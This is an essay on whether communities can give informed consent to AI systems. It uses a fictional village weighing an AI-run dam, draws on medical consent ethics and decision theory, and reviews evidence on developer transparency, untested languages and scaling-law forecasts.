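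The village might also have agreed on other terms, such as keeping a human operator at the gates during spring floods. In that case, it would have permitted a system with an operator, but the company has been running one without. This consent is best called defective. The company has to give the village the missing result, and the village may then keep, change or cancel the agreement, much as contract law often lets a deceived party keep or undo a contract.

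It will often be hard to know which of these cases applies. If the village voted 60 to 40, eleven people changing their minds would have reversed the outcome, and a year later few villagers can say reliably how they would have voted had they known about the test. The company created that uncertainty by hiding the test, so it seems fair to make it show that the test result would have made no difference.

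### Who judges what is material

A soft-drink company doesn't need to publish its secret recipe for a customer to validly agree to drink the product. Most customers neither need nor expect to know the exact blend of flavourings when they decide. But the presence of nuts is material to someone with an allergy, and the presence of alcohol is material to someone whose religion forbids it. The company can state either fact on the label and keep the rest of the recipe secret. An AI developer could likewise tell a people that its elders' recordings are in the training data without listing everything else it used.

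A community may object that this leaves the developer as the only judge of what is material. Unlike the community, the developer has read its files, and it gains by finding that very little in them is material. The wording of the disclosure requirement seems to confirm the worry, since it refers to what the seeker has reason to think and what she judges the other person would expect.

People can sincerely misjudge which information is material to consent. In 1963, researchers at the Jewish Chronic Disease Hospital in Brooklyn injected live cancer cells into 22 chronically ill patients and told them only that it was a skin test for immunity or resistance. The researchers considered it immaterial that the cells were cancerous, because they believed the body would reject any foreign cells, and they wanted to spare the patients needless fear. Bromwich and Millum reply that if the researchers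 expected the word "cancer" to put patients off, they had evidence that the patients ought to hear it. The same reasoning applies to a developer that hides a failed evaluation because the public would "misinterpret" it. The developer can explain why it thinks the failure is unimportant, but its own fear of the reaction is a reason to believe that the failure is material.

The reference to what people expect is a weaker point in the account. Millum and Bromwich include it because leaving something out can mislead people who expected to hear about it. If a doctor doesn't mention headaches after a lumbar puncture, most patients will assume that they aren't a risk, although up to a third of patients get one. But if AI vendors rarely mentioned their failed tests, people might stop expecting to hear about them, and the duty would have the same weakness as the professional standard. To avoid this,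 what people can "reasonably" expect has to depend on what they need for the decision. A direct question also helps, because once the villagers have asked whether the system failed any tests, the company can't plausibly say that it didn't know they wanted an answer.

Millum and Bromwich recommend that researchers first disclose the facts that people would probably find relevant, then ask each person what else they want to know. They note that a routine blood sample may need a much fuller explanation where people believe blood can be used in sorcery. Outsiders may not guess such concerns. A community can reduce the problem by writing down what would change its decision, but it can't compare its list with files it hasn't seen. Someone other than the developer has to check the files against the list.

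Suppose a surgeon explains an operation perfectly but leaves out that his patients die from it twice as often as his colleagues' patients do. Millum and Bromwich suggest that the performance rates of people who perform invasive procedures may be highly relevant to research participants, and that researchers ought to disclose them if so. The surgeon may answer that his record is private. Bromwich and Millum accept that privacy can outweigh the duty to disclose. If a volunteer has vowed never to support adulterers and asks a researcher whether she has been unfaithful, the researcher may decline to answer, provided she says openly that she is declining. But her marriage poses no medical danger to the volunteer, whereas the surgeon's death rate is a large part of what his patient is agreeing to.

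The surgeon has a better defence if, as Taylor holds, ignorance of a preferable alternative does not invalidate consent. He could say that his record shows only that there are better surgeons elsewhere. That defence seems wrong, because the patient's chance of dying would be just as high if there were no other surgeon in the country. A developer could similarly defend a failed evaluation by saying that every system on the market has faults, but even if that were true, the gates on this river would still open too late.

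### When a community can agree to a secret

In a blinded drug trial, volunteers agree not to learn whether they are getting the drug or a placebo, because knowing might change how they feel and what they report. Somebody holds the list of assignments, so the information is withheld. It may well be material, since a sick volunteer might leave if she learned she was getting the placebo. Her consent can still be valid because she knows that something is being kept from her, what kind of fact it is, and why the researchers are withholding it. She also knows both possible assignments and has agreed to take part in either case.

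The villagers could agree to something similar. For six months, the AI system would set the releases in some weeks and the old operators would set them in others. The fishers wouldn't know which weeks were which, so their opinion of AI couldn't bias their reports. A hydrologist the village trusts would hold the calendar and could reveal it in an emergency.

Dougherty discusses a simpler case, in which someone agrees to let a friend surprise them. They have released the friend from the duty to say what is coming, but only for the kinds of surprise they had in mind, so they could reasonably complain about a punch. Likewise, if the researchers in the drug trial secretly gave a third group a more dangerous drug, the volunteers' agreement not to know their group wouldn't cover it.

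These cases suggest that a community can knowingly accept a secret only under certain conditions. The developer has to say that it is withholding something, because otherwise people will assume its account is complete. It has to say what kind of information it is withholding, so that the community knows what it is agreeing to leave unknown. It also has to say why, since the need to keep a trial blind may justify a secret that the wish to avoid embarrassment would not (which reasons might justify trade secrecy is a larger question). Finally, the secret must contain nothing material to the community's decision, and someone independent must have checked this unless it is obvious. The blinded trial is an exception to this last condition only because the volunteer has considered and accepted everything the secret could be.

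A developer may object that the last condition is paternalistic. If the villagers know that the flood tests are secret and vote yes anyway, they have arguably waived their claim to see them.

People can waive information. Bromwich and Millum describe Gabriel, an experienced volunteer who stops reading the consent form after a few paragraphs because he trusts his doctor. His consent may still be valid, since the doctor offered to explain everything and he declined. Dougherty similarly holds that choosing not to know some facts doesn't invalidate a person's consent, provided the other party has met its duty to disclose them. In both accounts, the person declines information that is on offer. The villagers have had no such offer, so their vote shows at most that they prefer the system with its secret to having no system.

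Bromwich and Millum also consider a researcher who signs a lucrative contract not to disclose a drug's risks. She tells her volunteers about the contract and leaves them to decide whether they can choose sensibly without the information. Telling them about the contract isn't enough, because she already had a duty to disclose the risks and could not sign that duty away. An AI vendor is in much the same position if it signs a confidentiality agreement with its model supplier and then tells a town that the agreement prevents it from discussing known failures.

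Dougherty allows a community to accept a risk without grasping what the harms would be, if its members know roughly how likely and how serious those harms are. He does not extend this to people who don't know whether there are major risks, or who don't know the alternatives. In his example, a refugee trapped under rubble gives a thumbs-up to a medic who doesn't speak the same language. The medic has hidden nothing, but moving the refugee carries a 50% risk of paralysis, and the gesture isn't valid consent to that risk. Dougherty's rule is about people who have tried to understand a disclosure and failed, so it doesn't excuse a company that could disclose more. But it does suggest that the villagers can't waive the details of the flood tests unless they know at least roughly how often the system fails and how bad the failures are.

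A waiver is free only if the community could have refused it without losing something it was already entitled to. If the company tells the villagers that it will stop maintaining the old flood warnings unless they accept the system without seeing the tests, the waiver is not free, because they would lose warnings they need by refusing. The waiver is also doubtful if the company asks for it on the last day before the vote, when nobody has time to find out what they would be giving up.

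When a group waives information, the people who give it up may not be the ones who bear the risk. Shopkeepers who want cheaper electricity could outvote the fishers who stand in the river, and the secrecy would then apply to both. The community has to settle this through its own procedures, and a fair procedure would give particular weight to those whom a failure would hurt first. For example, the fishers could choose a delegate to read the flood tests in confidence, and the village could postpone its vote until she reports whether anything in them should change its mind.

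## Whether a community can consent to effects nobody can predict

Suppose the dam company has now handed over everything it has, including the failed flood test, and an independent hydrologist has confirmed that nothing is missing. The villagers still don't know how the AI system will change their fishing customs over twenty years, because nobody does. A sceptic would say that they cannot validly consent to it:

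1. People validly consent to something only if they know its material consequences.
2. Nobody can know all the material consequences of some AI systems in advance.
3. So nobody can validly consent to those systems.

If a community cannot consent to effects nobody can predict, a company cannot solve the problem by disclosing more. A company that hid a test result can publish it and ask the community again, but a company whose system has unpredictable effects cannot tell the community what they will be. It would have to justify running the system on some ground other than consent, or not run it.

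### Surrogates, parents and voice actors

Susan Dodds and Karen Jones made an early version of this argument in 1989, about surrogate motherhood. Before she is pregnant, a woman who agrees to give up a baby can't be sure how attached to it she will become. Dodds and Jones asked how she could give fully informed consent before she had those feelings.

In 2014 the philosopher L. A. Paul generalised the worry with her idea of a transformative experience. People learn something from such an experience that they could not have learned any other way, and it changes what they care about. Her best-known example is becoming a parent. Someone deciding whether to have a child has to imagine a life unlike any she has lived, and she may end up judging it by values she doesn't yet hold. Paul concludes that a prospective parent cannot decide rationally in the usual way, by comparing how much each option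 would be worth to her.

Edward Jacobs concludes in *Transformative experience and informed consent to psychedelic-assisted psychotherapy* that patients cannot give informed consent to psychedelic therapy, because the drug may change their values and they cannot tell beforehand whether the result will suit them.

In *Can AI be Consentful?*, Pistilli and Trevelin (2025) similarly argue that people can agree to the first use of their personal data in training a model, but can't meaningfully agree to everything the model might later produce from it. In one of their examples, a model trained on a voice actor's recordings for audiobook narration could imitate him delivering hate speech or endorsing a politician. They call this the scope problem and say it makes informed consent impossible.

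The example supports a weaker conclusion. The actor agreed to audiobooks, so anyone who makes his voice endorse a politician acts without his consent, but his consent to the audiobooks can still be valid. The company also has yet to decide whether to sell his voice to political campaigns, and it can promise not to. Pistilli and Trevelin mention agreements between the actors' union SAG-AFTRA and two AI voice companies that let actors opt in or out, though they consider it unclear how well these agreements protect anyone.

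Another example is the American retailer Target, which worked out which customers were pregnant from purchases such as vitamins, cotton balls and unscented products. Few shoppers could have foreseen this, but Target knew what its algorithm was for and could have told them, so their ignorance came from what Target withheld.

The sceptic can support the second premise with *Unpredictability of AI* (2019), by the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy. It quotes Rahwan and Cebrian, who say that even the programmers of complex AI agents cannot precisely predict some of the agents' behaviour. Yampolskiy concludes that AI can never be 100% safe, but adds that designers can make some predictions about their systems and so make them safer.

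Imprecise predictions are less of a problem for consent than for a guarantee of safety. The villagers can consent without knowing how many litres the gates will release next Tuesday, as long as they know whether a release could drown someone. The second premise is therefore true only of effects that are both unpredictable and material. How many current AI systems have such effects is an empirical question, but the argument is worth answering even if only a few do.

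### What a volunteer in a first trial knows

*Understanding, Communication, and Consent* notes that no one knows everything about an experimental vaccine, yet people typically think a volunteer can validly agree to receive it. If the sceptic's first premise were true, no volunteer could do so, a difficulty Bromwich and Millum raised about new drugs.

A sceptic who accepts that result and says that volunteers in early trials never really consent would be putting a volunteer whose researchers told her everything they knew in the same position as one whose researchers hid a known risk. Bromwich and Millum's two drug trials show how different those cases are.

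The first volunteer also knows that she is in an experiment, what substance she will take and for how long, what happened to the animals, and that something may happen that nobody has thought of. People consent to an act under a description, so it matters that the description is true. "A new drug whose effects in humans nobody knows" accurately describes what she will take. The villagers could likewise agree to "a system whose long-term effects on the village nobody can foresee". If the company had sold it to them as a proven system, they would have agreed to something else. Under the honest description, an unforeseen fault need not be one of Taylor's deal-breakers and defeat their consent, because they knowingly accepted the risk of one.

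### Villiger's defence of consent under ignorance

The philosopher Daniel Villiger has replied to the sceptics at length. According to Fyfe and Lanphier (2025), in *Autonomy Under Ignorance*, he examines how informed consent can remain valid when people cannot fully anticipate what a transformative treatment will do to them. He calls their ignorance irreducible when only undergoing the treatment would reduce it.

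Villiger first separates disclosure from understanding. A physician who tells a woman everything known about surrogacy, including that she can't foresee her own feelings, has withheld nothing. If her consent fails, it must be because she doesn't understand what she is agreeing to.

He argues that people can understand more than Paul allows, because a new experience usually has something in common with old ones. One of his examples is people with body integrity identity disorder, who feel that a healthy limb doesn't belong to them. Many of them tie up the leg and use crutches or a wheelchair, which teaches them something about how they would manage after an amputation and how strangers would react. A study of 21 people who later had an amputation found that they were very happy with their bodies and that none regretted the surgery. The village could also rehearse, by having its current operators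 imitate the system's hourly releases for a month, but the fishers would learn little from this about the effects in the twentieth year.

Villiger warns against judging consent by whether people later regret their choice, although he reports that most surrogate mothers have no regrets. About 20% of women sterilised at 30 or younger later regret it, but some of them may have understood the risk and been unlucky. Low regret is also hard to interpret, because a treatment can change people so that they approve of it. If few villagers miss the old fishing customs in twenty years' time, the system may have done no harm, or it may be that those who would have missed them moved away and nobody taught the customs to the children.

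One study found that people are about as bad at predicting their own feelings about transformative experiences as about ordinary ones. This suggests that transformation poses no special problem for consent, though it could also mean that people understand ordinary choices less well than is usually assumed. Still, a patient who reasons badly about an ordinary treatment can get help with her reasoning, while nobody can help her in the same way with facts that don't yet exist.

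Villiger's theoretical argument doesn't depend on such studies. Informed consent developed to move medicine away from paternalism, and patients needed to understand their treatment mainly to reduce the physician's advantage in knowledge. When nobody knows the outcome, the physician has no such advantage. The patient can still understand that there may be outcomes nobody can describe, and can decide to go ahead knowing this.

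Villiger concludes that irreducible ignorance doesn't prevent informed consent, as long as the physician discusses it openly. If ignorance did make consent impossible, physicians would presumably have to refuse these treatments to everyone, including patients who understood the uncertainty and still wanted to be treated. The consent requirement, which exists to protect patients' choices, would then restrict them.

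One step in this defence is doubtful, because a physician can be blameless and still not have consent. Villiger reasons that nobody has a duty to do the impossible, so a physician who can't describe an outcome has broken no duty, and the patient can therefore still consent. But a surgeon who operates on an unconscious stranger to save his life does nothing wrong, and the stranger still hasn't agreed to anything. The argument about paternalism is more convincing because it considers what consent is for as well as whether the physician is at fault.

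The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists protection, autonomy, prevention of abusive conduct, trust, self-ownership, non-domination and personal integrity as the main grounds for requiring informed consent. Ignorance weakens the protection argument, because people are worse at protecting themselves from outcomes they can't foresee. It seems to weaken the others much less. A village that can refuse an unpredictable system is less at the mercy of the company that built it, and can trust the company more if the company admits what it doesn't know. These are good reasons to ask for the village's consent even when nobody can fully inform it.

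### Steinberg's institutions

Etye Steinberg, in *AI, Radical Ignorance, and the Institutional Approach to Consent* (2024), accepts that some AI systems can change how they operate over time, so people who agree to the terms and conditions can't know what they are agreeing to in the future. He calls this the problem of radical ignorance. He observes that people face the same problem in other parts of life where they still seem able to consent, and he attributes the difference between those cases and AI to the institutions around them. In his view, consent can be valid without being perfectly informed if institutional conditions protect people's autonomy.

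Villiger and Steinberg could both accept the village's agreement to an unpredictable system, but under different conditions. Villiger would require the company to be open about what nobody knows, and the villagers to understand it. Steinberg wouldn't consider that enough by itself. If the village has no working institutions to protect its autonomy, its agreement may be invalid even if everyone understood the risk.

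First-in-human trials fit both accounts. Researchers tell volunteers that there may be unknown risks, an ethics committee reviews the plan, and volunteers can leave. *Three Principles for Testing Safety Critical Robotics and AI In Public* (Millar and Hepner, 2023) proposes extending some of medicine's protections to public tests of machines that could injure people. Testers would have to tell people they are subjects of an experiment and keep existing safeguards in place. They would also have to report adverse events, which would help the public scrutinise the test and help people decide when it should stop. On the river, this could mean keeping the old flood sirens and the human operators during any trial.

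Much of AI has reached the public without such protections. Issues in Science and Technology's *AI Lacks Ethic Checks for Human Experimentation* describes generative AI as an extreme case of unregulated experimentation, with no formal mechanism for considering potential harms. If Steinberg is right, people who accept the terms of a generative AI product may not have validly consented to its unpredictable effects. This claim is narrower than the sceptic's, because better institutions could make valid consent possible.

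Some institutional protections reduce people's ignorance about what they are consenting to, as well as the danger. The right to leave a trial, for example, lets a volunteer decide again each time the researchers learn something, so by the tenth week she is consenting on the basis of ten weeks' results. Other protections only reduce harm. Lifeboats make a ferry safer but have no bearing on whether the passengers agreed to sail.

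Becoming a parent is a harder test for Steinberg. No committee has to approve it and nobody can withdraw after the birth, yet few people think adults are unable to choose it. Steinberg could answer that a couple who conceive at home aren't mainly giving permission to somebody else. A couple who have fertility treatment do give permission to a clinic, which has rules and a duty to explain. Villiger has less trouble with parenthood, because prospective parents can know that they don't know what it will be like.

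People can consent to parenthood, which can change what they value, and to drug trials, where nobody can tell them what the drug feels like. But prospective parents can ask people who already have children. Trial volunteers can usually stop taking the drug, and most drugs won't change what they value. An AI system that regulates a river for twenty years may be new to everyone, hard to stop and capable of changing what the villagers value. The two examples don't settle whether people can consent to something with all three features.

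### Members who cannot leave, and members not yet born

The right to leave protects trial volunteers well, but it is of little use to a fisher who lives downstream of the gates and would lose his living if he stayed out of the water. Green (2023), in *Should AI Require Societal Informed Consent?*, makes a similar point about self-driving cars. Drivers sign forms when they buy the car, but the pedestrians it might hit never agree to anything. Green concedes that giving everyone in the United States a detailed consent form would be incredibly impractical. He wants a society-wide conversation about AI, and he notes that elected officials in a representative democracy are, at least in theory, looking out for the public.

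Such a conversation can produce a legitimate decision, but not the consent of everyone it binds. If the village votes 60 to 40 for a system with unpredictable effects, forty people will take part in an experiment they refused. No ethics committee would let a majority of patients on a ward enrol the rest in a drug trial. Villages do have to make some decisions for everyone by vote, such as where to build a road. But people who lose a vote about an unpredictable system, unlike those who lose one about a road, don't know what they have lost, so it is hard to compensate them beforehand and hard for the majority to say that it took their losses into account.

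For this reason, open discussion may be enough for one patient but isn't enough for a group. Each villager can decide what risks to take herself, but being well informed doesn't entitle her to risk her neighbour's safety. A majority that wants to accept unknown effects on behalf of a minority should at least limit what the minority could lose. Steinberg's emphasis on institutions seems right here. A village with savings and other work can also withstand a failed experiment more easily than one that depends entirely on the river.

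Nobody can ask the children who will be born during the system's twenty years. By the time they can answer, it will be too late for them to give or withhold permission, and their answer may depend on a childhood that the system helped to shape. Parents and others often have to decide for people who can't consent, but within limits. Research guidelines around the world limit how much risk researchers may impose on people who can't consent when only others would benefit. A community could apply the same restraint to its descendants. It could also make its agreement expire, so that today's children would decide for themselves as adults.

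A community that lasts for generations has some authority to decide for its future members, since it already does so whenever it moves a village or lets a ceremony lapse. The right to free, prior and informed consent belongs to a people as a whole, which includes more than its present voters. But this is also a reason for caution, because if today's members use that right to permanently give up something later members would have wanted, they make the right less valuable to those later members.

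Irreversible losses are the most serious problem. Consent to AI training can't easily be undone, which Pistilli and Trevelin call the temporality problem. Once recordings are in the training data, removing their influence from the model is hard and perhaps impossible at a large scale. Complete retraining would be costly and might still leave traces. If speakers of a small language let a company train a speech model on their elders' stories, strangers could be using it to produce fake stories three years later. The speakers could withdraw their consent and get the recordings back, but the model might still be able to imitate the elders.

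People need less knowledge to make a decision they can reverse, because they can correct a mistake after discovering it. But calling a decision reversible is itself a prediction. The dam company may sincerely promise that the village can return to human operators at any time. If the operators take other jobs in the second year and nobody trains new ones, the village will have a right it can't use. Somebody has to check what going back would require before anyone relies on reversibility.

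### Choosing without knowing the odds

"Nobody knows what will happen" can describe risk (known outcomes and odds), uncertainty (unknown odds) or ignorance (unknown outcomes). Wynne distinguishes the last two in the slides. The dam system's two misjudged floods in a hundred are a risk, at least while conditions on the river stay the same. The villagers face uncertainty if they can describe a bad failure but can't say how likely it is. They face ignorance if the system might affect the village in ways nobody has thought of.

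The sceptic's argument is weak where the villagers face only risk or uncertainty. Villagers who know that a failure could sweep away their nets know a material consequence, even if nobody can say how likely it is. They still have to decide what to do, and under uncertainty they can reasonably decide in more than one way.

Suppose the village can accept the system permanently, refuse it, or try it for a year with the option of going back. The villagers have agreed on three possible outcomes and given each a rough score, where 0 means life as it is now. The scores are invented.

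| Option | System works well | Little difference | System fails badly |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Accept | 10 | 2 | −40 |
| Refuse | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Reversible trial | 5 | 1 | −5 |

If the villagers knew the odds, they could multiply each score by its probability and add up the results in each row. If there is a 25% chance that the system makes little difference, accepting has the highest expected score as long as the chance of a bad failure is below 10%. Between 10% and 40% the trial is best, and above 40% refusing is. The villagers don't know whether the chance is 5% or 50%, so they can't use this calculation to decide.

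Maximin, one rule that can be used without knowing the odds, means choosing the option whose worst outcome is least bad. The worst outcomes are −40 for accepting, 0 for refusing and −5 for the trial, so a community following maximin would refuse.

Another rule is minimax regret. An option's regret in a given outcome is the difference between what it would give the village and the best the village could have had in that outcome. If the system works well, the best score is 10, so refusing has a regret of 10. If it fails badly, the best score is 0, from refusing, so the trial has a regret of 5.

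| Option | Regret if it works well | Regret if little difference | Regret if it fails badly | Largest regret |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Accept | 0 | 0 | 40 | 40 |
| Refuse | 10 | 2 | 0 | 10 |
| Reversible trial | 5 | 1 | 5 | 5 |

Minimax regret favors the trial, which has the smallest figure in the last column. The two rules give different answers from the same scores, and no further fact about the dam would show which rule is correct, because they reflect different attitudes. Maximin suits a village that has lost people to a flood and wants above all to prevent more deaths. Minimax regret makes more sense for a village that also fears missing out, perhaps because its young people are leaving to find work.

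The choice of rule therefore belongs to the community. The company's engineers may know more than the villagers about how the system could fail, but not about how the villagers ought to weigh a missed opportunity against a loss. A consultant who gives the villagers a single recommendation without naming the rule behind it has made part of the decision for them.

Whoever chooses the options also influences the decision. If the company offers no trial, the largest regrets are 40 for accepting and 10 for refusing, and the village refuses under both rules. A company that believes in its system therefore has a reason to offer a trial. The scores also don't show who bears the losses. A village total of −40 might mean that three fishers drown, or that everyone pays a little more for electricity.

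Both rules require the villagers to have listed every outcome, which they cannot do under ignorance. Yampolskiy (2022) warns in *On the Controllability of Artificial Intelligence* that a worst-case scenario may leave out unknown unknowns, so the real worst case may be worse than the one people planned for.

Adding an outcome missing from the list can move the answer toward refusal or away from it. Suppose the system could slowly destroy the village's fishing customs, which would score −200 if the village accepts, −60 under a trial that goes on too long, and 0 if it refuses. The trial's largest regret rises from 5 to 60, and refusal becomes the best option under minimax regret. Or suppose a flood is coming that only the AI system would notice in time. If refusing scores −60, the trial −30 and accepting 0, refusal has the worst outcome of the three, and the trial becomes the best option under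 maximin. Refusing had looked safe only because the villagers assumed that life without the system would stay the same.

The villagers can compare how much each option exposes them to surprises, even though they can't evaluate an outcome they haven't thought of. They can ask how many of the gates the system would control, who would be standing in the river, and how long it would take to put a person back in charge. The company can answer most of these questions before the vote, which gives the village some idea of how much it could lose.

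## How much about current AI systems is secret, untested or unpredictable

Communities deciding about real AI systems face the same mix of gaps in their knowledge as the fictional village did with its dam company. Most of the best-known developers publish little about their training data. Nobody has tested their models in most of the languages and settings where people might use them. Researchers can forecast a future model's average performance much better than any particular ability. The evidence about secrecy is the firmest, because anyone can check whether a company has published a figure, while it is hard to show that nobody knows it.

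### What companies publish about their models

Researchers at Stanford and other universities have scored AI companies' openness since 2023. Their latest index, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman et al., 2025), assessed 13 developers of foundation models, the large general models on which other products run. It used 100 one-point indicators, of which 34 cover the data, labour and computing power that go into a model, 30 cover the model and its release, and 36 cover how people use it and what the company does about harm. Seven companies wrote their own reports, and the researchers compiled the other six from public documents. Two researchers scored each item separately and agreed on 89%. The companies could then correct or add to the record, which raised their scores by almost ten points on average.

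The average final score was about 41. IBM got 95, while xAI and Midjourney got 14 each. Anthropic, Google, Amazon, OpenAI, DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba averaged 36. The overall average had been 58 a year earlier, but the two figures aren't comparable because 55 of the 100 indicators were new and half as many companies wrote their own reports. Some companies did become more secretive. AI21 Labs, for example, published the computing power, energy and carbon emissions of its training in 2024 but not in 2025.

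A missing point shows that a company hasn't published the information, but not whether the company has it. The table gives the results for some questions a community might ask. The last column is a judgement about why some companies haven't answered, based on what a developer has to know to build and sell a model.

| Question | Companies that disclosed it (of 13) | Likely barrier at the others |
| --- | --- | --- |
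| How much data went into the model? | 5 | Withheld |
| What mix of languages is the data in? | 2 at most | Withheld, or untested if nobody has counted |
| From whom did the company license data? | 1 | Withheld |
| How much energy and water did training use? | 2 | Withheld, by the company or its cloud provider |
| How much do people use the model, in detail? | 0 | Withheld |
| What risks did tests find before release? | 4 | Withheld or untested |
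| How well do the safeguards work? | 3 | Withheld or untested |
| How many test questions were already in the training data? | 0 | Often untested |

At most two of the companies, IBM and Writer, disclosed which languages their data contains. Eight others disclosed nothing about the properties of their data, and three disclosed only its size.

Developers almost certainly know how much data they used to train a model and whose books they licensed, but they may not have checked whether the training data contains the test questions. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review by more than 100 experts of evidence from before December 2025, most developers neither track nor disclose this overlap. If a model has seen the questions before, a good score may reflect memory rather than ability. A community therefore has reason to ask about the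 overlap, but many companies would have to say they haven't checked.

A high score in the index doesn't guarantee that a community could get answers to its questions, such as how much water a data centre used. Wan and colleagues also gave a point to a company that said it lacked a figure and named whoever had it, such as the cloud provider that ran the training. They generally did the same when a contract forbade disclosure, provided the company was clear about the contract. That is reasonable in an index of openness, but it leaves the community without the figure.

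IBM's score suggests that much of the secrecy is a choice. Wan and colleagues conclude the same from the wide spread of scores, although they also mention pressures that companies share, such as copyright lawsuits that discourage them from describing their data. But IBM is not typical. It estimated the total cost of one Granite model at $10 million, while a leading model costs hundreds of millions, and it sells mainly to businesses. According to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index*, the project's website, the four companies that sell mainly to businesses earned about five times as many points on data and computing power as the rest. A company with a popular chatbot could argue that it has more to lose from openness than IBM does, but it would have difficulty arguing that openness is impossible.

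The scores describe the companies' flagship models of May 2025, such as OpenAI's o3 and Anthropic's Claude 4, which newer models have since replaced.

### What model cards and safety frameworks leave out

Many developers release a new model with a model card or system card, a document about how they trained and tested it. Wan and colleagues found that these documents generally omit essential facts about the model. Amazon, Google, Midjourney, Mistral, OpenAI and xAI earned no points for basic model information, which includes the model's size and architecture.

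A community can often do without details of a model's architecture, but it should be more concerned about which test results companies publish. Twelve of the 13 companies published tests of what their models can do, but only four evaluated risks before release and published the results with the model. Two companies released the code and prompts that outsiders would need to repeat the capability tests, and only IBM did so for its risk tests. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* adds that xAI and Midjourney share nothing about their models' risks or any steps to reduce them. Wan and colleagues suggest that the imbalance has a commercial reason, since good capability results help sell a model while a published risk could encourage lawsuits. People who rely on model cards will therefore tend to learn more about a model's strengths than its dangers.

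Some companies also publish a safety framework, which describes how they plan to manage risks as their models become more capable. Bengio and colleagues count 12 that published or updated one in 2025. A framework is most useful to a community if it specifies how much risk is too much, and seven of the 13 companies in the index disclosed such thresholds. But there is no established way to validate a developer's decision to accept a risk before release, so outsiders mostly have to take the company's word that its model is below the threshold. Several companies also have written rules for how their models should behave, but some publish only parts of them.

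Model cards usually accompany released models. Bengio and colleagues note that leading companies use more capable systems internally, which outsiders know even less about.

### Languages, places and settings without tests

Bengio and colleagues describe an evaluation of AI models in 83 languages, which found much lower performance in languages that have few digital resources or use a non-Latin script. In another study, models correctly answered 79% of questions about everyday culture in the United States and 12% of questions about Ethiopia. Most standard tests are in English, and even the 83-language evaluation leaves out almost all of the world's roughly 7,000 languages. These gaps are untested effects, since someone could write questions about the villagers' river in the villagers' own language, just as someone wrote the questions about Ethiopia.

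Safety results may not carry over between languages either. The safeguards that developers add late in training sometimes fail when a user writes in a language that was rare in the training data, so speakers of a small language can't rely on safety tests in English. At most two companies in the index disclosed the mix of languages in their data, so these speakers usually can't find out how rare theirs was, which makes it harder to see that a test is missing.

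AI models also affect people who never use them. Models tend to leave poorer areas out of their recommendations, such as those for restaurants, and they recall facts about lower-income countries less accurately. A district that depends on visitors could lose business this way without anybody there knowing why.

The 2026 edition of the experts' review concentrates on risks at the frontier of AI capabilities, such as cyberattacks and loss of control. It leaves out bias, privacy, copyright and environmental damage, which the 2025 edition covered and which many communities would ask about first.

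### The gap between tests and real use

A model can also do well on a test and badly in practice, even in English. Bengio and colleagues call this the evaluation gap and give several causes: models can find shortcuts through multiple-choice questions, laboratory tasks are tidier than real ones, and nobody can list in advance every way people will use a general-purpose model.

Two studies show that test scores can fail to reveal unsafe answers. In one, researchers trained language models to sound warmer, and the models became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as endorsing a conspiracy theory or giving unsafe medical advice. Their scores on standard tests stayed about the same. In the other, which covered more than 300,000 real medical interactions, models with strong test scores still gave some unsafe or ambiguous answers.

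How well a person and a model do together also depends on the person, so the model's accuracy alone is a poor guide. In one study, programmers believed AI was making them more productive, but it slowed experienced programmers by 19% on complex tasks. The tools have improved since then, so the 19% is probably out of date. The programmers' misjudgement still matters, because a community that tries a system and asks its members whether it helped may get the wrong answer.

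Most of what is unknown about current AI systems is untested rather than unpredictable. A clinic considering a triage chatbot could try it with its own nurses and patients for a month and count the mistakes. *A five step roadmap to closing the AI evaluation gap*, an article on the OECD's AI policy site, reports growing agreement across countries and among leading experts that the evaluation gap must be closed promptly.

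Other effects take longer to appear than any reasonable trial would last. Bengio and colleagues write that it can be hard to tell whether changes in how AI users behave and make decisions are short-term adjustments or lasting shifts. They think this matters especially in schools, because early use of AI may shape children's skills and habits. A school deciding whether to use AI could not first run a trial long enough to show how it affects seven-year-olds once they are adults.

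### Why averages are easier to forecast than abilities

A community that accepts a system and its future updates also has to consider models that don't exist yet. The best forecasts of what those models will do come from scaling laws, which relate a model's performance to its size and to the amount of data and computing power used to train it.

Developers first train a language model to predict the next word in a huge body of text. The loss measures how wrong these predictions are on average, and it tends to fall smoothly as computing power increases. A common form of the law is

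L(C) ≈ L₀ + a·C⁻ᵇ

where C is the computing power and L(C) is the loss. Researchers estimate the constants L₀, a and b from small models and use them to predict the loss of a large one. Bengio and colleagues report that scaling laws have held across a millionfold range of model sizes, but caution that they are observed patterns, which may break down at larger scales. The loss is relatively easy to forecast because it averages over an enormous number of predictions, so a surprising change in a few of them hardly affects it.

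For the same reason, the overall loss is a poor measure of a rare ability. Suppose one word in 10,000 of the training text is in the villagers' language, and the loss on those words is 6 for a small model and 3 for a larger one. The larger model might write usable sentences where the small one writes gibberish, but this improvement would reduce the overall loss by only 0.0003.

Useful tasks also tend to require the model to get many steps right in a row. If a task has 20 steps and the model succeeds at each with probability p, independently of the others, its chance of completing the task is p²⁰.

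| Success rate per step | Chance of completing all 20 steps |
| --- | --- |
| 80% | 1% |
| 90% | 12% |
| 95% | 36% |
| 99% | 82% |

A model that improves steadily at single steps will seem to learn a task made up of many steps suddenly. Someone who measures the single steps can predict the jump, but small errors in her forecast for each step become large errors in her forecast for the whole task. If she expects 95% per step on a 20-step task and the true figure is 93% or 97%, the model will complete the task 23% or 54% of the time instead of 36%. *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) reports that carefully chosen measures remove some of the irregularity in such forecasts but not all of it. On some tasks, performance falls as models get larger, or falls and then rises.

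Developers then change the model in post-training, for instance by teaching it to follow instructions. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) points out that this can alter performance substantially even when the computing power used in the first stage stays the same, so models of similar scale can perform very differently. The paper therefore estimates the upper range of what models at a given scale can do after post-training. A community worried about misuse may find this upper estimate more helpful than a single predicted score.

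Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, reanalysed existing data to see how well the loss of small models predicts larger models' performance on particular tasks. They found a close fit to a linear scaling law in only 39% of cases, and seemingly harmless changes to an experiment could completely alter the trend. The other 61% may still be predictable, since performance might follow a regular curve that isn't a straight line, but a forecaster would need to know the shape of that curve beforehand.

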